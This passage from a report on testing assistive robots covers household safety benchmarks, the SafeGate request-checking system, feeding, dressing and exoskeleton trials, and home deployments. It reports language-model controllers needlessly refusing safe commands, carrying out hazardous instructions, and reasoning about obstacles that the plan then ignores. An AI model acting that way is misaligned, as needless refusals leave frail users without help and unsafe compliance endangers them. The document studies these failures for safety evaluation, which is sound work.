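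*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that this planner outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. It stopped a humanoid robot when someone was near and restarted it once the area was clear. Like speed and separation monitoring, that rule would not suit a feeding arm. Hansen and Xu also tested how well the model finds the moment of a key event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Its average error was 0.96 seconds. A spoon moving at 7 centimetres a second would travel almost 7 centimetres in that time, so a feeding arm would still need a faster run-time limit to stop it.

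*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because it neither certifies a whole robot nor settles what that robot may do at a particular site. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, such as healthcare. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes earlier models, states that their ability to stop for people is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

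### Tests that carry out the plan

Other test sets run the model's plan in a simulated home. SafeAgentBench has 750 household tasks, of which 450 are hazardous. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the systems tested refused only 5–10% of the hazardous instructions. According to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), one of these systems, ProgPrompt running on GPT-4, refused 7% of the detailed hazardous tasks and brought about the dangerous result in 51%. In the other 42% it did not refuse, and it avoided the dangerous result only because it failed at the task, so a more capable robot could be more dangerous.

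*Inspect Robots* (2026) tested six current models as robot controllers on four unsafe instructions. Four of the models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials. The other three instructions could endanger people in the room, for instance by starting a fire, but none of the six models refused any of them more than 5% of the time. On ordinary robot tasks, Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Four instructions are too few to estimate a general refusal rate, but they show that a model can refuse one obvious harm without refusing others.

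The team set up each test set and ran it on a first model in under two days, whereas recruiting frail volunteers for a trial can take weeks.

A model can recognise a danger and still plan badly. In AGENTSAFE, another simulated test set, even models that perceived hazards well rarely refused dangerous instructions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a system that discussed the obstacles in its way in its written reasoning but ignored them in its plan. It also mentions an evaluation in which a leading model moved a robot's hand directly. The evaluators halted the physical tests after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

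The order of actions can matter as much as the result. IS-Bench, which covers 161 household scenarios with 388 risks, checks whether the robot takes each precaution at the right step. A robot that tests the bathwater after the resident has got in would fail such a check, even if the water later cooled to a safe temperature. Instructing the models to reason about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks.

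All three simulated test sets concern general household dangers. *From bits to atoms* (2026), another survey, warns that generic safety tests are not enough for specialised settings. A robot might learn never to leave a stove on but not learn that a glass of water can be dangerous for someone who has had a stroke.

### SafeGate: checking a request before acting

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, built a system called SafeGate that checks every request before the robot acts on it. A language model fills in a matrix with 12 cells. It looks for four kinds of hazard, which the researchers adapted from ISO 13482 and ISO 12100. It considers the request alone, then adds the surroundings, then the user. For the invented request for water, the matrix might look like this:

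| Hazard | Request alone | With the surroundings | With the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | None | Water spills on a hard floor | Thin liquid enters her airway |
| Psychological | None | The robot mentions her stroke in front of others | A blunt refusal upsets her |
| Operational (beyond the robot's abilities) | The glass slips from the gripper | The camera can't tell thin water from thickened | She can't grip the glass when the robot lets go |
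| Consequential (danger left behind afterwards) | None | A neighbour with the same restriction drinks from the glass | She drinks the rest when nobody is there |

This resembles expert hazard analysis, except that a language model does a new analysis for each request. Its instructions require it to list missing information about the user instead of assuming that nothing is wrong.

SafeGate then matches each hazard to a library of precautions written by people and applies fixed rules to decide on the request. It rejects the request if nothing can prevent a severe hazard. It prompts a person for input if a critical fact is missing, if it is unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented, or if the library has no matching entry. Otherwise the robot may go ahead, and software checks a set of safety conditions before and after each action. Anyone can read the rules and predict the decision from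 a given matrix. But if the language model misses a hazard, the rules can't account for it and the request can pass.

Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate's decisions on 230 commands they had labelled safe, unsafe or ambiguous. They compared SafeGate with two language models that judged the commands directly, and with SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that check commands or plans against safety constraints. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all ran on GPT-4o.

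| System | Unsafe commands allowed | Safe commands blocked or queried | Ambiguous commands queried |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0% | 7% | 28% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 48% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0% | 88% | 72% |
| SELP | 26% | 14% | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 39% | 25% | Cannot ask |

SafeGate handled 177 of the 183 clear commands (97%) correctly and missed none of the 100 unsafe ones. By the $3/p$ rule given earlier, we can be 95% confident that it misses at most about 3% of such unsafe commands.

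SafeGate did much worse on the ambiguous commands, where the right response was to ask. An example is a request to take a bottle from the fridge to someone in the bedroom, without saying what is in the bottle. SafeGate asked about only 28% of these commands, while GPT-4o alone asked about 91%. The reported rates imply 46 ambiguous commands. If every command counts equally, and blocking or querying an unsafe command counts as correct, SafeGate got 83% of all commands right and GPT-4o alone got 81%. Obi and colleagues accept that SafeGate's handling of ambiguous commands needs more work.

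They also ran 30 hazardous scenarios in a simulated home, and SafeGate blocked them all. A system that refused everything would have done equally well, because the test included no safe scenarios. Because SafeGate let nothing through, the simulation did not test its checks on the robot's actions. The researchers tried these checks on a physical robot but report only qualitative results, so there is much less evidence for the checks than for SafeGate's decisions.

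The test set has more unsafe commands than safe ones, but nearly all requests in a care home would be reasonable, so even a 7% rate of needless refusals could mean that most refusals were needless. If ten of every 1,000 requests were unsafe, SafeGate would stop all ten and about 72 harmless ones at the measured rates. GPT-4o alone would stop about 477 harmless ones.

This would annoy someone who can fetch her own water, but a resident who can't lift her arms may go thirsty. If the library has no entry for a hazard, SafeGate asks the user to create one, which few frail residents could do. The care home could send these questions to a carer, but the resident would have to wait until one was free.

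## Trials with people in the laboratory

Researchers invite people into a laboratory and let a robot dress, feed or support them to learn things that simulators and test sets can't show, such as how a sleeve feels when it catches on the wearer's elbow and what the wearer does next. Designers can use a simulator to measure how far the sleeve has moved up the arm, and a test set to check whether a robot planned to fetch the right coat.

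### How researchers set up a trial

Most trials compare controllers. Each participant uses the new controller and at least one other, called a baseline, so having unusually long arms, for example, affects the scores of all the controllers that person tries. Researchers randomise the order because people tire and improve with practice. They also avoid telling participants which controller is running, since people may give higher ratings to whatever they think is new. The choice of baseline matters because almost any controller looks good compared with one that nearly always fails.

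Researchers need to set a rule for task success in advance, such as "The sleeve covers a mark on the shoulder." They often measure contact force with a sensor at the robot's wrist. In dressing, this sensor measures the total pull on the garment, so a seam can dig into the skin even when the reading is modest. Researchers can also count interventions, the times when someone had to stop or help the robot. A spoonful that reached the mouth only because a researcher nudged the robot's arm should count as a failure.

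Researchers measure comfort and trust by asking participants to rate statements on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task was. These ratings can reveal that a robot is unpleasant to use, but they are weak evidence that it is safe. A participant can come to trust a feeding robot completely after 30 gentle spoonfuls without ever having coughed, and so without seeing how the robot responds to a cough.

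Before a trial, an ethics committee reviews the plan and participants give their consent. Researchers may try the robot on a manikin first, or use virtual reality, as He and colleagues did with their scratching robots. They also limit what the robot can do, for example by programming the arm to give way like a spring when someone pushes it, and they let participants end any attempt. Stopping during dressing can also be dangerous, as Delgado Bellamy and colleagues pointed out in their hazard analysis. Researchers tend to start with people who can easily pull away, so early trials provide the least evidence about the users at highest risk.

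### Dressing

In *One Policy to Dress Them All*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a controller that pulls a sleeve up a person's arm. The controller takes a point cloud of the arm and garment from a depth camera and outputs a small movement of the gripper. The researchers found it hard to train a single controller for all arm positions, so they divided the positions into 27 ranges and trained a separate controller for each. They then trained one controller to imitate all 27, a step called distillation. In simulation, the reward penalised high forces on the arm, but the physical robot used only the camera and could not sense the force of a snag.

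The 17 participants were aged 19 to 29, much younger than most people who need help to dress. Each raised their right arm into one of five positions and held it still while the robot, which was already holding the garment, pulled the sleeve on. The five garments ranged from a sleeveless vest to a long-sleeved cardigan. Each participant took part in 30 attempts, 25 with the distilled controller and five with a baseline that had learned all the positions at once. An attempt ended when the garment covered the shoulder, when the participant asked to stop, after 75 steps, or after 15 steps without progress. It counted as a success if the garment covered a marker four-fifths of the way up the upper arm.

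The researchers compared the controllers on the 85 combinations of person, position and garment that both had attempted:

| | Distilled, all 425 dressings | Distilled, 85 matched dressings | Baseline, 85 matched dressings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the arm covered | 86% | 86% | 63% |
| Success rate | 57% | 66% | 1% |
| Median rating of "The robot successfully dressed the garment onto my arm" (1 to 7) | 5 | 6 | 3 |

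The abstract gives the 86% figure, but the 57% success rate would matter more to a carer. A sleeve that sticks just above the elbow covers most of the arm, but someone still has to finish pulling it on. At this success rate, someone would have to do so in more than two out of five dressings.

The same controller had succeeded in all 50 attempts on a manikin. It did worse on people, even in the arm position most like the manikin's. Wang and colleagues suspect that some participants' arms had shapes outside the training data, and that people moved without noticing. In failed attempts, the gripper sometimes moved up and down without advancing, and the garment sometimes caught on the arm. The simulated cloth stretched more than the real garments, so the controller could pull too high in simulation and still get the sleeve on.

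The controller was designed on the assumption that the arm would stay where it was in the first camera image. In an extra test, one participant moved an elbow or shoulder after that image was taken. The robot still succeeded after three changes of 5 degrees, but failed when the participant bent the elbow inwards by 10 degrees. It also succeeded in four dressings during which a participant's arm kept moving by up to 10 centimetres. These results are encouraging, but they come from only eight dressings.

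To limit force, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, kept a camera-based controller trained in simulation and added a second network that predicts how much force each possible movement would put on the person. Simulated cloth does not produce realistic forces, so this network learned from dressing trials with the physical robot. At each step, the system generates a set of possible movements, discards those whose predicted force exceeds a chosen threshold, and carries out the one that the camera-based controller considers most probable. If every movement exceeds the threshold, the robot makes the one with the lowest predicted force. The actual force can therefore still exceed the threshold, because the prediction may be wrong and the robot keeps moving even when no option meets the limit.

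The researchers first tested the method in a simulator with different physics from the one used for training. The robot covered 74% of the arm, compared with 77% for the camera-based controller alone, while the average force violation fell from 45.45 to 2.65 in the simulator's own units. They then ran 240 dressing trials with ten participants, who again kept their arms still, and report that the method greatly outperformed earlier ones while keeping forces low.

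More recent trials have dropped that condition. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) compares a new controller with a camera-based one and with Sun and colleagues' method during seven large arm movements, which the researchers chose to represent tremors, spasticity and shifts in posture. Four of the movements and both garments were absent from the data used to adjust the new controller, so the trial tested it under a modest distribution shift. Participants rated the force, their comfort and whether the robot had dressed them.

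In *Dressing in Motion* (2026), participants chose their own starting position. In one test they followed movement patterns typical of daily life, and in another they moved without a script. The researchers report that their controller outperformed every baseline in dressing progress, tolerance of movement and comfort. Unscripted movement is a better test than movements scripted by the designers. It is still a poor substitute for a spasm, because someone who moves on purpose can anticipate the movement and stop when the sleeve starts to hurt.

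### Feeding inside the mouth

Most feeding robots stop in front of the mouth, so the user has to lean forward. People who can't do this need the robot to put the food inside their mouth, where a mistake can injure them. Early trials of in-mouth feeding were small. *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (2021) reports a trial with six people, none of them disabled, because of Covid restrictions. *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) compares several robotic methods with a human feeder in a trial with 11 participants, who rated the paper's new system as the safest and most comfortable of the robotic methods that placed food in the mouth.

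Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues (2024), in *Feel the Bite*, tested a system with 13 people who had various medical conditions and all needed help to eat. Two cameras on the robot's wrist, one above the utensil and one below, track the mouth even when the utensil hides part of it. Once the utensil touches the person, a learned classifier uses the cameras and a force sensor to identify the kind of contact, such as an accidental knock outside the mouth, a bite, a spasm, or the tongue guiding the utensil to where the person wants the food.

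After the classifier detects a bite, the robot moves the utensil out of the mouth. When it detects a spasm, the robot switches to a controller that keeps the contact force as low as possible, so the utensil moves with the user's head. If the classifier mistook a spasm for a bite, the robot would withdraw the utensil along its own path instead of following the user's movement.

The classifier learned from 3,072 contacts, 512 from each of six people without mobility limitations, who produced every kind of contact on request. Its examples of spasms were therefore imitations. It decides from the first tenth of a second of contact, so the differences between real and imitated spasms have little time to appear.

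Jenamani and colleagues tested the parts of the system separately before the full trial. On images of two people, with a utensil added digitally, the mouth tracker had a typical error of 3.69 millimetres. Two methods from earlier feeding robots had errors of 83 and 110 millimetres on the same images. The researchers took the reference positions from a standard face model applied to the unobstructed images, so 3.69 millimetres is the difference between two estimates, not a distance measured on a face. The tracker also updates only five to ten times a second, so a utensil moving at 7 centimetres a second would travel 0.7 to 1.4 centimetres between updates.

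Fifteen volunteers without mobility limitations sat strapped into a wheelchair and acted out moving the head, talking and having a spasm, three situations that people with such limitations had helped to choose. Participants compared continuous tracking of the mouth with a method that located it once, when it first opened. They preferred continuous tracking for its safety, comfort and timing, among other qualities.

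In the full trial, the system fed all 13 care recipients, who found it safe and comfortable and rated it highly for acceptability. This is better evidence for a care home than any of the dressing results, because the participants were the people the robot is for. It also suggests that a classifier trained on imitated contacts can work for people with very different bodies. But a group of 13 can't include every condition that affects eating, and a spasm at a particularly bad moment may be too rare to occur in a few meals.

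### Walking with an exoskeleton

Hip exoskeletons are easier to test on volunteers than robots that feed people. The usual outcome is the wearer's energy use, which researchers estimate from breathing. In the trial by Yuan and colleagues described earlier, a controller trained in simulation reduced healthy adults' energy use by 7.2% to 27.7%.

Those savings are relative to wearing the same exoskeleton switched off, which isolates the effect of the controller. A buyer would want a comparison with walking without the exoskeleton, which would also include the effort of carrying its weight. Suppose wearing it switched off raises energy use by 10%. The participant with the largest saving would then use $1.10 \times 0.723 \approx 0.80$ times as much energy as without it, a saving of about 20%. The participant with the smallest saving would use $1.10 \times 0.928 \approx 1.02$ times as much, an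 increase of about 2%.

Energy measurements taken during steady walking don't show how a controller responds to a stumble. To test that, researchers would have to trip people on purpose, with a harness to catch them, and record whether the motors help or hinder them as they regain their balance. People who have had a stroke are more likely to stumble than healthy 30-year-olds, and might regain their balance differently.

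*Pathology-Informed Personalized Exoskeleton Assistance for Post-Stroke Gait Rehabilitation via Simulation-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to train controllers for stroke patients, whose movements are scarce in existing data. The method alters recordings of healthy walking to resemble impaired walking, trains a controller on large amounts of this artificial data, and keeps the assistance within limits that a clinician can interpret. It then freezes most of the network and adjusts the rest with a few samples from the clinic. This should help with the differences between patients, but it complicates the trials. If the adjustments differ, each patient uses a slightly different controller, so a good result for one patient is weaker evidence about another.

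### Whether users can predict the robot

People adapt to a robot as they use it, which can make them safer if they learn to predict its actions. Eder and colleagues argue that people instinctively expect a moving machine to behave like a person, and that only experience changes this expectation. For example, people would expect a robot with a head and eyes to look towards a source of danger. Eder and colleagues conclude that a robot that chooses between tasks should signal its next action clearly. They cite earlier work in which operators valued transparency and control over greater autonomy, but report no experiment of their own.

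To measure predictability, a researcher could start a movement, pause it and ask the participant what the robot will do next. If there are two possible answers, guessing would be right half the time, so only a score clearly above 50% shows that the participant can predict the robot. The researcher should also ask how sure the participant is, because a user who is confident and wrong may put her hand in the arm's path, when she would have kept it away had she known she couldn't predict the arm.

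People may improve from practice alone, so a test of explanations needs a second group that practises as much but receives no explanation. Mehak, Jain and colleagues (2023) proposed an experiment of this kind in *Understanding and Quantifying Human Factors in Programming from Demonstration*. Participants would guide a robot arm by hand to teach it two tasks, placing an object on a target and sliding one along a slider. Some would also learn how the robot turns demonstrations into behaviour. The researchers planned to compare the quality of the demonstrations and to measure workload using the NASA questionnaire, pupil size recorded by an eye tracker, and body movements.

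Mehak and colleagues expect the explanation to help people teach the robot better and with less effort, and they cite earlier evidence that people perform better when they understand a robot more accurately. Their paper describes a planned experiment and has no results. The experiment would measure how well people teach a robot, which is related to how well they can predict its behaviour but isn't the same. A good teacher may know which demonstrations help and still be surprised by what the robot does with a new object.

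Practice is a particularly unreliable guide to how learned controllers will behave. After thirty normal spoonfuls, a user expects another normal one and has no warning of the rare case in which the arm swings to the other side. An explanation such as "The arm waits while you are talking" may be true at nearly every meal but wrong in a case that matters. A useful test would therefore include situations in which researchers already know that the controller behaves oddly. Researchers would also need to repeat the test after each update, because users who have learned one version may have the wrong expectations of the next.

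### One handover tested in three ways

Trials can also show whether proofs and simulations correctly predicted a robot's behaviour. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster and colleagues applied all three methods to BERT 2, a humanoid robot with a programmed controller. BERT 2 picks up a table leg, holds it out to a person and announces that it is ready. The person replies, looks at the leg and pulls gently. The robot should let go only if its sensors confirm the person's gaze direction, hand position and pull.

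Ten adults took part, eight of whom already worked with or studied robots. None had a disability that would affect the task. Each practised until they had succeeded three times in a row, which took three to six attempts, and then did ten handovers.

Model checking gave a success rate of almost 100%. The robot succeeded in 80 of 100 simulated runs and in 88 of 100 runs with people.

The model was too optimistic because the robot in it could never drop the leg. The modelled robot's sensors could also keep taking readings for up to 100 seconds, so a few wrong readings hardly mattered. The simulator was too pessimistic because its values for weight and friction were rough guesses, and the robot dropped the leg in a fifth of the runs. When the researchers tested the physical robot's grip without a volunteer, it dropped the leg three times in 100.

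Neither method had predicted the most common failure with people, which was that the person pulled too gently for the robot to detect. This happened in seven handovers. In three others, the motion-tracking system lost track of the leg, and in two the robot dropped the leg. The gentle pulls matter most for assistive robots, because a frail user might pull that gently every time.

Webster and colleagues then corrected the model and the simulator. In the model, they gave each sensor one chance per handover, used the failure rates from the trials, and added a software fault that had appeared in one of 500 new simulations. The chance that nothing goes wrong became

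$$0.929 \times 0.969 \times 0.98 \times 0.998 \approx 0.88$$

for the pull sensor, the tracking, the grip and the software. The corrected simulator gave 87.8%. The researchers regard the close agreement as grounds for more confidence in the result. It does show that they had found the main causes of failure. But they took the failure rates from the trials and adjusted the simulated pull by trial and error until it gave a similar rate, so the agreement is not independent confirmation of the 88%.

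The remaining differences are more informative:

| | Model checking | Simulation | Trials with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control software crashes | Missing from the model until a simulation exposed it | 1 of 500 runs | None in 100 handovers |
| Robot exceeds its speed limit at the start | Model has no speeds | 63 of 500 runs | 20 of 98 handovers |
| Robot comes within 10 centimetres of the person | Model has no distances | Never | 90 handovers, always below the limit of 25 centimetres a second |
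| Robot lets go when the person isn't ready | Never | Never, in 53 runs | Situation never arose |

The trials would probably have missed the crash. If it happens once in 500 handovers, the chance of not seeing it in 100 handovers is $0.998^{100}$, or about 82%. The simulation did not capture how close people come to the robot, which is a serious gap in a test of safety around people.

The last row matters most for a robot that hands someone a cup of hot tea. Every volunteer was ready every time, so the trials did not test whether the robot would keep hold of the cup when someone was not ready. In simulation, the researchers counted the person as ready whenever the sensors reported that they were, so their check could not detect a sensor error. In the model, they set the chance of such an error to zero because they had not seen one in the trials, where it could not have occurred. The favourable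 results in all three columns therefore provide no evidence about what the robot does when its sensors wrongly report that someone has hold of the cup.

Engineers could run the same simulations and trials on a learned controller, since both depend only on what the controller does. The model would be harder to adapt, because Webster and colleagues wrote it to follow the known steps of the robot's program.

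### How much a clean trial proves

The $3/p$ rule given earlier also works in reverse. After $n$ independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Sixty trials without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 5%, and 300 with a rate of up to 1%, at which Rachman and colleagues' imagined care-home robot would make 100 mistakes a day. A single failure in $n$ trials raises the upper limit from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. In Wang and colleagues' study, most participants had sore arms after 30 dressings. Supporting a limit of one failure in 10,000 would require 30,000 dressings without a failure, or 1,000 volunteers at 30 dressings each.

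The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated trials on one person are not. Suppose a feeding arm works for 19 people out of 20 and always fails for the twentieth, who has a tremor. If the testers serve 60 spoonfuls to one volunteer chosen at random, they have a 5% chance of discovering the problem, the same as if they had served one spoonful. If they serve one spoonful to each of 60 volunteers, the chance is $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%.

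Real trials fall between these extremes. Statisticians describe the overlap with a number $\rho$, which is 0 if two trials on the same person are no more alike than trials on different people, and 1 if one trial on a person determines all the others. With $m$ trials per person, $n$ trials are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Webster and colleagues published each volunteer's results, so it is possible to estimate $\rho$ for the handovers. Four of the ten volunteers had no failures, while two had seven of the 12 between them. This gives a $\rho$ of roughly 0.09, which means that the 100 handovers were worth about 54 independent ones. If all 100 had been independent, the 95% range for the true success rate would run from about 80% to 94%. Calculated from the ten volunteers' individual scores, it runs from about 78% to 98%. Ten people are too few to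 pin down $\rho$ itself, and the uneven failures could be partly chance.

Webster and colleagues looked for effects of robotics experience and of practice over the ten tests, and found neither. They accept that a larger group might reveal weak effects. Neither analysis would detect a stable personal habit unrelated to experience, such as pulling gently.

If $\rho$ were 0.1 for the dressing controller, the 425 dressings would give about as much information as 125 independent ones. More dressings of the same 17 people would add little, and none would show how the robot handles a shoulder stiffened by a stroke. For the same reason, the result of *Feel the Bite* is best counted in people. If a system feeds all 13 people in a trial, the testers can be 95% confident only that it would fail for no more than about a fifth of similar people, and only if the 13 were a random sample of them.

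The rule limits the failure rate only for the population and conditions tested. The controller succeeded in all 50 trials with the manikin in one position, which gives an upper limit of 6% on its failure rate for that manikin in that position. With people in five positions, the same controller failed in 43% of dressings.

With a learned controller, the result also applies only to the set of weights tested. Training the controller again, even with the same method and data, may produce one that is easier to defeat, as with He and colleagues' two scratching robots, so the new controller needs its own test. If developers repair a dressing robot by retraining it on the positions in which it failed, it will do better on those positions, so they need new participants, and preferably new garments and movements, to find out whether it has improved for anyone else.

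## Observation in homes and reports of accidents

Volunteers in a laboratory trial use the robot for a few hours, and a researcher can stay within reach of the stop button. In a user's home, the robot has to cope with pets, visitors and poor light. The user's health changes, and the people around her begin to rely on the robot when they plan their days. Few assistive robots with learned controllers have been used in homes, so the evidence comes from small deployments, one company's test of household chores, and injury reports on older machines.

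### Feeding robots outside the laboratory

*Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), a paper about robots that help people eat with others, reports that Nanavati and colleagues have taken a feeding robot into homes, offices and cafeterias. Conditions there can differ from a laboratory's in ways that affect a learned controller. In a cafeteria, for example, a friend's face may be closer to the camera than the user's. The paper also reports that real-world evaluations of feeding robots have had good results for safety and comfort, and lists cost, complexity and limited adaptability among the remaining barriers. These barriers also slow safety research, because a robot that is too awkward for everyday use serves few meals and so gives researchers few chances to observe rare failures.

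FEAST, a feeding system that its developers have deployed in homes, combines learned and programmed parts. The user says or types a preference, and the language model GPT-4o uses it to change the robot's behaviour tree, a programmed structure that sets the order of the robot's steps and the conditions for each. If the user asked the arm to wait until she looked at it, the model could add that condition before the step that moves the spoon to her mouth. Engineers can read an altered tree far more easily than altered weights. A fixed check could reject any change that removed the pause after a cough, but it would not catch a harmless-looking change that the user never asked for. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* also describes a speech interface built on a language model, which 11 older adults used to control a feeding robot called Obi.

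An earlier home test involved Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs). *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* describes how he fed himself at home by operating the robot through a screen. The robot used its cameras to pick up the food and deliver it. The researchers had first tried the system in the laboratory with nine able-bodied people, then with eight people whose disabilities made it hard to eat unaided. The first author also tested it on himself over a long period during development.

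Such self-testing can reveal faults that appear only after many meals. But a developer who has eaten from his own robot for months knows when to lean forward and when to keep still, and may no longer notice doing it. Evans's meals are better evidence of what a user with paralysis needs. They show that one such person could use the robot at home, but not how often it would fail for others.

### A prompting robot in New Hampshire

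ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 that works in the apartment of Brenda and Brian Marquis, both 59, in Durham, New Hampshire. Brian has dementia and has lived with a brain injury since a car crash in 2012. Brenda uses a motorised wheelchair. Several times a day the robot leaves its charging station and asks Brian, for example, whether he wants to exercise, then plays a video for him to follow. It also reminds him to eat, drink, take his medicine and wash.

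AP describes the robot as "piloted by" a University of New Hampshire laboratory, which probably means that the laboratory runs the trial, not that someone drives the robot remotely. The robot was in the apartment by 21 April 2026, when AP photographed the couple. AP doesn't give a start date or say how many prompts were missed or how often the laboratory visited, so the story is evidence of how the couple use the robot and feel about it, but not of how reliable it is.

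The reminders follow a programmed care protocol, which hangs on the couple's wall. The robot uses its own cameras and sensors and others in the home to work out where it is and who is in the room. Such recognition often relies on learned models, so a programmed schedule can still go wrong in ways its author did not foresee. For example, the washing prompts begin only after Brian enters the bathroom. If the system mistook Brenda for Brian, she would hear his prompt and could report the error. If it failed to detect Brian, it would give no prompt, and Brian, who needs the robot because he forgets, might not notice the omission.

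Brenda used to order groceries online because she was afraid to leave Brian alone for long. Now she leaves him with the robot while she goes out to shop or play mahjong. This is a large benefit, but it also changes the risk. When she was in the next room, she could notice a missed medicine reminder or a fall. When she is out, someone or something else has to notice, and AP does not mention whether the robot can call for help. She goes out partly because the robot works well, so a hazard analysis done before delivery would need to include the time Brian spends alone with it.

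### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, has run a much larger test, but of chores rather than bodily care. On 17 September 2026 it published results from testing Helix 2.5, a neural network that controls its humanoid, in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where the company had collected no data. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the rules. The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold towels so that the four corners came within an inch of meeting, or make a bed. It had up to a minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel. An attempt counted as a failure if the robot only partly finished the chore or a person stepped in for safety.

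The robot completed 237 of its 420 attempts (56%), according to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. An otherwise identical network without one stage of training completed 9% (Леви gives 8.3%). That stage used Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks. Figure's *Introducing Index* puts the number of uploaded videos at over 16 million. Both networks then received the same training in the three chores, with data collected elsewhere.

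Figure designed the test carefully in several respects. It fixed the grading rules in advance, kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the chore data, used the same weights in every home, and compared the two networks blind. But the results are the company's own, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have not had independent peer review.

A 56% success rate does not mean that nearly half of the robot's movements failed. Suppose that it tidied rooms at its average rate for all three chores, that each room had 14 toys, and that each toy was an independent chance to fail. Its success rate per toy, $q$, would then satisfy

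$$q^{14} = 0.56, \qquad q \approx 0.96$$

The same calculation for the 9% network gives about 0.84 per toy. A modest improvement on each toy therefore makes a large difference to the number of finished rooms. Even at the better rate, a feeding arm would mishandle about one spoonful in 25, or roughly one per 30-spoonful meal.

Anyone assessing safety would want to know how the other 183 attempts failed. Under Figure's rules, an attempt that leaves a towel corner an inch and a half out of place counts the same as one that someone had to stop because the robot was about to fall on them. Counting both as failures makes sense for a buyer who wants folded towels, but only the second kind matters to a frail person sitting in the room.

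The test provides evidence about distribution shift in rooms and objects, which were new to the robot, but almost none about shift in people. Figure rented the homes, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese report on the test, and none of the chores involved touching anyone. Handling objects such as towels does not show how the robot would respond if a person flinched, or whether it would pull hard enough to hurt them. Market Business News cautions that existing research on care robots does not establish that humanoids now on the market can provide personal care safely. It also reports that BMW added safety barriers and partitions when an earlier Figure robot worked at a BMW factory for ten months.

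Figure also successfully predicted a network's average error. It trained four networks on increasingly large portions of Index and used the smaller ones to forecast the largest one's error at predicting recorded actions. According to Infobae, the forecast was off by only 0.54% of the change in error across the whole range. The forecast does not predict individual movements, such as how the robot would respond if a resident grabbed its wrist.

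People will help some home robots remotely. The company 1X is taking orders for a humanoid called NEO and plans to let owners book a remote expert for unfamiliar or complicated tasks. The experts may prevent accidents, but unless the records distinguish the movements they direct from the controller's, the controller will seem more reliable than it is.

### Injuries from exoskeletons

Powered exoskeletons have a longer published injury record because therapists have used them for years with people who have spinal cord injuries or have had a stroke. Most of the exoskeletons in the published studies follow programmed walking patterns. Findings about injuries from the frame's pressure on the skin or the load on a bone also apply to learned controllers, because the body responds to the force regardless of what produced it. However, the frequency of wrong movements in these studies cannot be used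 to predict how often a learned controller will make them.

Studies usually count adverse events, meaning any harm to a participant's health during the study, whatever its cause. A comparison group is therefore essential for interpreting the count. In *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, a randomised trial, the 78 people assigned to use an exoskeleton had 18 serious adverse events, while the 83 who received standard care had 28.

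The researchers counted 11 fractures during the study and linked two to the exoskeleton. Both happened as the person first stood up and stepped, without a fall. X-rays suggested that the heel bones might already have been broken, so the team added foot X-rays to the screening and had no more fractures linked to the device. Choosing users more carefully made the device safer, and testing the controller alone would not have revealed the need for this change.

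Screening can miss a weak bone. *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users* reports that one participant broke both heel bones after three sessions, despite thorough screening by an experienced physiotherapist. The researchers suspect that the fractures resulted from fragile bone combined with the force at heel strike, which is about 36% of body weight in such a device. A healthy person's foot routinely bears more than that when walking, so a force cap based on healthy people could allow a fracture, and a person with little feeling in their feet might keep walking without noticing it.

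Falls appear rarely in these records, partly because researchers prevent them. All 15 articles reviewed in *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury* describe precautions such as an overhead tether or someone standing close by. In one article, the tether caught three participants when they fell over six days of training. Programming errors caused three falls by two of the participants, and faulty crutches caused more than ten by the third.

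*Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* appears to describe the same study but attributes the falls differently. It reports that two of the three patients fell while starting to walk with crutches and only one fell because of a programming error. It therefore attributes one fall to the controller, whereas the other review attributes two. A recording of each fall could show which count is correct.

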